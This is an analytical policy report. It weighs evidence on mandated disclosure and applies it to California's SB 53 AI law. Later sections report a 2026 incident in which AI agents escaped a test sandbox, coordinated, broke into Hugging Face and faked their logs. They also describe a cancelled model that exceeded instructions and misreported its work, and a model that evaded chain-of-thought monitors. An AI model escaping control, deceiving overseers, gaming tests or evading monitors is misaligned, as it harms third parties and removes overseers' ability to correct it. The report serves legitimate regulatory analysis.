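Mines provide cleaner evidence. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law changed only where they appeared and who was likely to see them. Researchers could compare registered owners with the many unregistered ones, who were subject to the same federal safety law.

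Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at mines with registered owners, relative to other mines. Productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners changed more than their paperwork. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to clear miners out of a hazardous area.

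Stricter inspections, rather than disclosure, might explain the study's findings. Inspectors became stricter after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, and they may have concentrated on large companies, which are more likely to be registered. Christensen and his co-authors considered this and judged that greater awareness of safety was the more likely cause.

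Disclosure had an even larger effect in the drinking water industry. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Households can't switch water suppliers, so fear of losing customers cannot explain the result. Managers may have feared angry calls or local politicians.

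Mines and water suppliers already had to meet binding safety standards, and disclosure informed people of violations. These studies therefore measure how much disclosure adds to regulation, and they provide little evidence of how well it would work as a substitute.

### Restaurants in Los Angeles

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows are the standard example of disclosure that works. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county's board voted for the grades in December, and they took effect in January 1998.

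Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness was the most important result, because higher scores alone might have meant only that inspectors had become more lenient. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, have since adopted grades, often citing the illness finding. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that this finding came up in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

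Ho and his co-authors had believed the finding themselves. While designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they discovered that hospital admissions varied too much from year to year for them to detect even a 20% effect, so they returned to Los Angeles and extended the hospital data from five years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, had struck Southern California before the grades began, and cases were already falling. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and his co-authors applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found the same apparent benefit, even though those counties had not introduced grades.

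In a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) conceded that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. It was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, and they suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but illness began to fall before the grades existed, and the end of the outbreak explains that earlier fall.

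Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on diners and inspection scores, so those findings still stand. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study of restaurant listings in San Francisco, also found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12%. But without the illness finding, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

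This also weakens part of the theory behind disclosure laws. The Harvard researchers cited earlier treated restaurant grades as a model for other policies and, according to Ho and colleagues, relied only on the Los Angeles evidence for this.

### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added surgeons' names in 1992, the year Pennsylvania introduced similar report cards. Death rates after surgery fell, and several researchers credited the report cards with improving care.

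A surgeon can also lower their death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Report cards adjust for how ill patients are, but surgeons know things about their patients that the data leave out. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

To test for this, Dranove and his co-authors studied elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. They chose this group because hospitals can refuse someone a bypass but can hardly refuse to admit a heart attack patient. The published version, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), reports that bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill than those elsewhere, measured by the hospital care they had needed in the previous year.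 Bypass operations became more common, but only among the healthier patients.

Sicker patients fared worse under the report cards. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Among all heart attack patients, the death rate did not fall and may have risen slightly, although data on surgery patients alone would have suggested that the report cards lowered it by about one percentage point.

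These results cover only the first few years of the report cards, and Dranove and his co-authors warned against using them to judge report cards in general. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, as good information ought to ensure. The researchers also suggested grading hospitals on everyone with a given illness, so that refusing an operation would no longer improve a hospital's score. Later evidence was more favourable. Healthcare Economist's *Does putting health care report cards online matter* (2014) describes a study by Chou and co-authors, which found that after Pennsylvania put its report cards online in 1998, hospitals in more competitive markets spent more on each patient and fewer of their severely ill patients died.

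### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandatory disclosure laws nearly always disappoint. Ho and colleagues quote them calling disclosure a "spectacular failure". In the 2011 article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* and a later book, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them fairly, and people have to read, understand and use them. Most people don't, because they face too many disclosures and don't want to become experts before every decision. Legislators keep passing these laws anyway, because they cost the government little and offend few people, and may therefore neglect better remedies.

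California fits the last part of this argument well, since SB 53 replaced a bill that would have prohibited some releases. But the governor had vetoed that bill, so SB 53's supporters could reasonably answer that the alternative was no law.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider draw many of their examples from mortgage papers, medical consent forms and terms of service, which ordinary people have to read themselves. Ryan Bubb, another law professor, replied in a 2015 review of their book that the best design for disclosure was still an open question. The study of mines supports Bubb. Miners and their families did not have to read the financial reports, because investors and managers read them. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider were right to be suspicious of restaurant grades. They doubted the "sensational" fall in illness five years before anyone published a re-examination of it.

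### Planning duties and the Supreme Court

The best evidence on process duties comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but generally let each factory set its own targets. In a 2007 paper, Bennear compared about 31,000 factories across the country and found that those with a planning duty reduced their reported toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, though the effect lasted only about six years.

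A plausible reason is that planning reveals cheap improvements, such as fixing a leak or replacing a solvent, and factories run out of these. The companies also estimated their own releases, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Still, the duty to plan changed what factories did, even though the law did not require any particular conclusion.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, imposed process duties on a far larger scale. It requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. These actions include granting permits, so the law also affects private companies that want to build on federal land.

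In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court decided how far this duty goes. A company wanted to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State that was home to a large herd of mule deer. The Forest Service estimated in its study that the resort would reduce the herd by no more than 15%, while state wildlife officials feared a loss of up to half. The Forest Service approved the resort, but a lower court ruled that the agency needed a complete plan for reducing the damage and an analysis of the worst case.

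The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had properly studied the effects, it could lawfully decide that skiing was worth the loss of 15%, 50% or even 100% of the herd. It also did not have to analyse the worst case, because the government had withdrawn the regulation that required this analysis.

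Environmental impact statements have delayed and changed projects. In April 1970, a federal judge temporarily blocked the trans-Alaska oil pipeline, partly because the government had not properly assessed its environmental effects as the National Environmental Policy Act required. The oil companies had planned to bury almost all of the pipe, although government geologists warned that hot oil would thaw the frozen ground and leave the pipe without support. By the time construction began, engineers had redesigned the pipeline, and more than half of it now runs above ground. But legislatures can override process duties. In November 1973, during an oil crisis, Congress authorised the pipeline and barred most further challenges under the act.

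Nobody knows how often this happens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2014 that the government had little data on the number, cost or benefits of its environmental reviews. Delay is easier to measure. Impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House office that oversees them, though projects may spend some of that time waiting for money or other permits. Projects can also fail after surviving a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in favor of the ski resort, but its developers faced years of further opposition and disputes over water and never built it.

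Much of the act's force comes from the courts. Opponents can sue, and a judge can halt a project until the agency has done the study properly. Agencies usually win these cases, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies even more. But the prospect of a lawsuit gives an agency a reason to answer objections before it approves a project. SB 53 gives opponents of a release no comparable right to sue.

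### What separates the successes from the failures

| Duty | Who measured the harm? | Could the audience switch? | Was there a binding rule behind it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | The companies | Investors could, neighbours hardly | For some pollutants, with more from 1990 | Releases fell, but the cause is uncertain |
| Mine-safety records | Federal inspectors counted violations; owners reported injuries | Investors could | Yes | 13% fewer injuries |
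| Drinking-water reports | Suppliers, through required tests | No | Yes | 30% to 44% fewer violations at larger suppliers |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Yes | Yes | Diners responded; health benefit unproven |
| Surgery report cards | The states, from hospital data | Some patients could | Not for death rates | Sicker patients did worse at first |
| Pollution planning | The companies | No | For some pollutants | About 30% lower releases, for about six years |
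| Impact statements | Agencies, by forecast | No, but it could sue | Courts could require a proper study | Some delays and redesigns; no reliable totals |

Whether the audience can switch to another company seems to matter less than the theory suggests. Violations by water suppliers fell sharply even though their customers could not leave, while the evidence for better health among diners, who could easily eat elsewhere, did not hold up. For both mines and water suppliers, the published information showed whether a company had broken a binding rule, so readers didn't need to judge what counted as dangerous. A credible threat of further regulation may also have helped, especially with toxic chemicals, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

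Restaurants also had to meet binding hygiene rules, so such rules do not guarantee success. Seven examples are too few to separate the effects of the different conditions. All of them except impact statements involve repeated activity. A mine operates every day, and a factory's managers can reduce emissions a little each year, learn from their mistakes and try again.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

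Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure on mine injuries because those injuries happen regularly. No AI release has yet caused mass casualties as SB 53 defines them, so researchers have no baseline rate to compare against. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster and a law cut that chance by 13%, as disclosure did for mine injuries, they would need about 86,000 releases with the law and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even if the law halved the risk, they would need about 4,700 of each. Nobody will be able to test SB 53 this way, and the disasters needed for the test would do more harm than the result could justify.

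Researchers could study smaller harms instead, such as fraud or deleted files, but it would be dangerous to assume that a developer that reduces these is also reducing the risk of a catastrophe. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel concluded that the company had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries, such as slips and falls, for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions. The mine study likewise found fewer injuries, but it can't show that disclosure made another disaster like Upper Big Branch less likely.

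A 13% improvement is welcome in a mine, but it would be far too small for AI releases that could each start an epidemic. But developers also make some decisions repeatedly, such as releasing several models a year, updating their filters and changing who has access. The evidence from mines and factories gives some reason to expect disclosure to improve these routine safeguards.

This evidence gives less reason to expect a developer to cancel a release. Mines gave up about 0.9% of their productivity, and factories with planning duties could start with the cheapest changes. But the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples would give up $2 billion by holding back its model. The closest equivalent to a factory fixing a leak is adding safeguards, which a developer can do and still release the model.

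Share prices are a more promising source of pressure than fines. The confident developer in the last section would hold back only if disclosure cost it more than $1.75 billion. When a mining company disclosed an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.39%. The same fall would exceed $1.75 billion at any company worth more than about $450 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth several times that. But mining investors were reacting to a federal inspector's finding that lives were at risk. SB 53 does not provide for such an inspector, and a developer's own statement that its model is safe is unlikely to alarm investors.

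This difference in who does the measuring may be the most serious weakness in the comparison. County inspectors visit restaurants, and their results are roughly comparable from one restaurant to another. AI developers largely choose and run their own tests, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. A developer can therefore improve its record by choosing what goes into it, as the heart surgeons did. It might skip a test its model would probably fail, or keep its most dangerous model for internal use and publish no report on it. Internal use would at least keep the model away from outsiders, but the public record would not show the danger inside the company. California receives confidential summaries of that danger, but Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care* (2012) concludes from two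 studies of surgery that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them.

A model release is more like a dam than a restaurant kitchen, because a better report next year cannot undo the flooding of a valley or the download of a model's weights. Impact statements were designed for such decisions and come before them, while SB 53 lets a developer publish its assessment on release day. The pipeline's builders changed their design during a court-ordered delay. SB 53 would impose no such delay on the makers of Heron, the hypothetical model. Even if a court could impose one, the rule in *Robertson* would require it to let them proceed once their study was adequate.

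## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

California does not send inspectors to AI developers under SB 53, so it relies on the companies to report when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. Agents built on those models (programs in which a model acts largely by itself) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get material that would help them pass the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate and about 700 joined the attack. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this.

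### How the facts came out

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* dates the escape to around 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July and made its own announcement on 21 July.

This order of events shows a weakness in any reporting duty. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report. The law also lets members of the public file reports, but Hugging Face could not have named the developer on 16 July.

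More details came out in August. At a security conference, OpenAI staff described how the agents had cooperated, and the company published a longer report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. Their inquiry covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is a good source on what the agents did, but it cannot settle the question a regulator would most want answered, which is whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

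California requires companies to disclose when hackers have stolen certain personal data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that no comparable rule requires a developer to tell the public when its own models did the hacking. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their models within days of OpenAI's announcement, but nobody outside the industry knows how many others there have been.

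### Why California required no report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a State Assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The statute's wording, in AGORA's copy, largely explains why.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | What happened in July | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
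| Harm on a catastrophic scale (over 50 casualties or $1 billion) | Agents gained access to five customer datasets | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows a greater catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs and attacked another company | Arguable |

The fourth category requires a report only if an incident meets all of several conditions. The first is that a frontier model was involved. OpenAI says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and on a more capable internal model that did most of the damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model's training exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If it did not, an attack by that model alone would not have had to be reported, however serious.

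The definition also requires that the model used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the definition in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs now make this requirement fairly easy to meet.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking within a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company or attack outsiders. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that.

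The last requirement is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to meet, because an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But the clause requires risk, not harm, and the July agents did two of the three things SB 53 lists as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. They carried out a cyberattack without supervision and escaped control. A state lawyer could have reasonably argued that OpenAI had to report. OpenAI could have replied that gaining access to five datasets is weak evidence that its agents could do a billion dollars of damage.

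Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI's fuller report, but the report did not visibly change the office's position. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local, for a 9 September article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is also circular. Someone usually has to investigate an incident before they can say whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but the report is meant to prompt that investigation. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws will have the same problem.

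California's legislators partly created the gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that they addressed opponents' concerns by limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If the third category covered any loss of control, even without an injury, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in.

Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not the model had deceived anyone. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased.

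The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't easily find out, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office's first public summary, which will contain only anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027.

### What Europe's rule caught and what it missed

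OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI warns against treating this as proof that the European reporting duty works well. The AI Act's duty applies to "serious incidents", a term that legislators defined for finished AI systems and never adapted to the models behind them. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the break-in, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

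The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same. Neither text is binding, but the Commission enforces the act and says it will follow its own guidelines. LawAI argues that the wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

It is less certain that the act applies to models still being tested. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty, since the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. LawAI answers that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. Once a released model has contributed even indirectly, LawAI argues, the developer must also give information about the unreleased one. This reading is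 sensible, but it depends on when the incident happened. If the same agents had escaped a month earlier, OpenAI could have argued that no model on the market was involved.

The AI Office received a report on the Hugging Face break-in, which became public anyway, but OpenAI did not report an earlier incident that might have served as a warning. In May, the company's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

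### Proposals to change SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the act to cover models during training and evaluation, make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

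OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it does not clearly cover agents that take over parts of OpenAI's own network, as California says a group of them did. A regulator should want to hear about that kind of escape because it can come before an attack on anyone else.

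Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the new duties could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI, but he accepts that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often can't.

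LawAI recommends requiring developers to report a list of events that they can observe without judging how much each adds to the risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, any model that bypasses its controls and any autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and would cover near misses. LawAI also wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The state's emergency office could demand records and testimony.

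Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law that the state could update as threats evolved. But the act's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed here. Newsom has since issued an executive order asking state agencies to recommend a new definition that would cover escapes like OpenAI's.

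The definition had not changed when LawAI responded to that order. In late October, legislators were still questioning company executives and calling for new safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The legislature's deadline for passing bills in 2026 was 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, so a new definition is unlikely before 2027.

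### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act under older laws while the AI statute awaited amendment. In September he announced a formal investigation of OpenAI, and on the 30th he subpoenaed the company. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, also demanded information from it. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, and the state says that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. The complaint's title page doesn't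 cite SB 53, but a violation of that act could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The other incidents may not have been dangerous, but the public cannot judge that without the details, which the state accuses OpenAI of withholding. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

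In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected customer data or its products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, had sued over the break-in in September under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

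The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money or profits that OpenAI gained improperly, and court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. The total could be far larger if the court counted people instead. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation of a similar law for each person the sellers had misled. For a million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, though judges can set a much lower figure.

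The court orders matter more for restraint than the money does. A judge could tell OpenAI to stop running such tests until it can contain and monitor its agents, which SB 53's penalty section does not allow. The state also would not have to show that anyone came close to causing 50 casualties. On this evidence, general consumer and nuisance law has already done more than SB 53. It has led to a subpoena, a previously undisclosed figure and a request for a binding order, whereas SB 53 did not even require a report.

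General law has limits too. Nobody knows whether courts will accept that a badly secured AI test is a public nuisance, and the case could take years. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised, so a company that promised less would be less exposed to it. SB 53 can help by requiring large developers to publish their promises. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework. But OpenAI had voluntarily published such a framework since 2023, so SB 53 contributed little to this part of the case.

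### What a report in May might have changed

A lower reporting threshold would have added little in July. OpenAI discovered the escape on 18 or 19 July, so a report would have been due on 2 or 3 August, nearly two weeks after the company disclosed the escape publicly. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether internal use was involved, and OpenAI had already voluntarily disclosed more than that.

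The case for a lower threshold rests on events in May. Besides the RubyGems incident, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website that month, according to Mission Local. The complaint alleges that, in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Whether OpenAI ignored or missed them matters because a company has no duty to report an incident it has not discovered.

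If LawAI's definition had been in force and OpenAI had recognised one of these incidents by 31 May, its report would have been due by 15 June, more than three weeks before the July escape. The emergency office could not have halted the tests, but it could have alerted the attorney general. The table assumes that Bonta would have responded as quickly from that earlier date as he actually did.

| Step | Actual date | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Same pace from 15 June |
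|---|---|---|---|
| Formal investigation announced | 1–9 September | 42–50 | 27 July to 4 August |
| Subpoena | 30 September | 71 | 25 August |
| Suit | 16 November | 118 | 11 October |

Even the first step would have come after the break-in. Bonta might have moved faster after a direct warning, or more slowly, since a flood of junk packages is less alarming than an attack by 700 agents. Either way, reporting to an office that cannot act would probably have been too slow to prevent the July attack.

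A report in mid-June might have had more effect in Washington, where federal officials were already influencing the release of GPT-5.6 by vetting the organisations that could use it. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government, so the report could have reached those officials some three weeks before OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol public. They would have needed to know whether the May agents ran on a related model, and the short description in SB 53's form might not have included that.

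The report could also have changed OpenAI's behaviour. Someone at the company would have had to write down that its agents had attacked outsiders, and a senior manager would probably have asked whether the next test was safe to run. Tightening a test environment is an easier decision than cancelling a model, but OpenAI later said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that believed its agents were contained would have been reluctant to accept such costs and delays in June because of some unwanted software packages.

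## AI releases delayed, restricted or cancelled in 2026, and what caused it

After OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks, delayed its next flagship model in August and cancelled another in September. Anthropic had already withheld a model from the general public in April. No authority ordered any of these steps, so they are good evidence of why a developer holds back when the decision is its own.

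| Case | What the developer found | Rule it applied | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | A leap in hacking ability | None; the company's judgement of this model | Gave access only to selected partners | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, on 9 June |
| OpenAI's training pause, after the July break-in | Its agents had escaped a test | None that it named | Stopped some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer | The largest run resumed on 28 August |
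| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August | It might be able to attack well-protected systems by itself | The "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own framework | Delayed it, then limited its hacking abilities | Release on 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | It exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | OpenAI's internal standard for alignment | Cancelled it | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

These are only the cases that became public. SB 53 requires a company to report on each new model it releases, but doesn't require a public report on a model it shelves. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the September cancellation after the Wall Street Journal reported it earlier the same day. Companies may have quietly dropped other models, so outsiders can't tell how often developers show restraint, or whether they show it more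 often now that the law is in force.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would not offer the model to the public. In the company's tests, Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it could turn many of them into working attacks. Anthropic gave the model to its partners in Project Glasswing, who maintained widely used software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had anything as capable.

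Anthropic stated in the system card, the safety report it published with the model, that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. The company seems to have made a judgement about this particular model instead of applying a rule.

A company can also gain publicity by announcing that its model is too dangerous to sell. A June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear that Mythos offered much practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore real enough to explain the decision, even if Anthropic also benefited from the publicity.

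On 9 June, after its partners had had nine weeks to find and repair flaws, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The model was of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic executive Dianne Penn called this release "deliberately more conservative".

### The training pause and the delay of Astra

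After the break-in, OpenAI first restricted its own research. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Many of these tasks involve running code, so a model can attack other computers long before any customer uses it.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company discovered the break-in, it immediately stopped its most capable models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, about forty days after the discovery.

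One of the models OpenAI was training was Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 6 August OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, explains that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

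The finding had consequences before release because OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still expected to release the model eventually.

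More testing confirmed the danger. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had broken out of a well-defended web browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and had combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI now rated the model as Critical without qualification, and released it two days later.

By then OpenAI had added safeguards it considered sufficient. On a set of prompts written to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI had further filters behind them. The company also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, using the hardest tasks from the same test. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and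 Astra never did. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work.

The delay was short, though nobody outside OpenAI can measure it because the company had not announced a release date. The August finding could have added at most 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September. Training pauses in July may have added more.

OpenAI also released Astra with an unsolved weakness. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged this acceptable because the model misbehaved less often overall. That judgement may have been right, but OpenAI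 did not need outside approval to release the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

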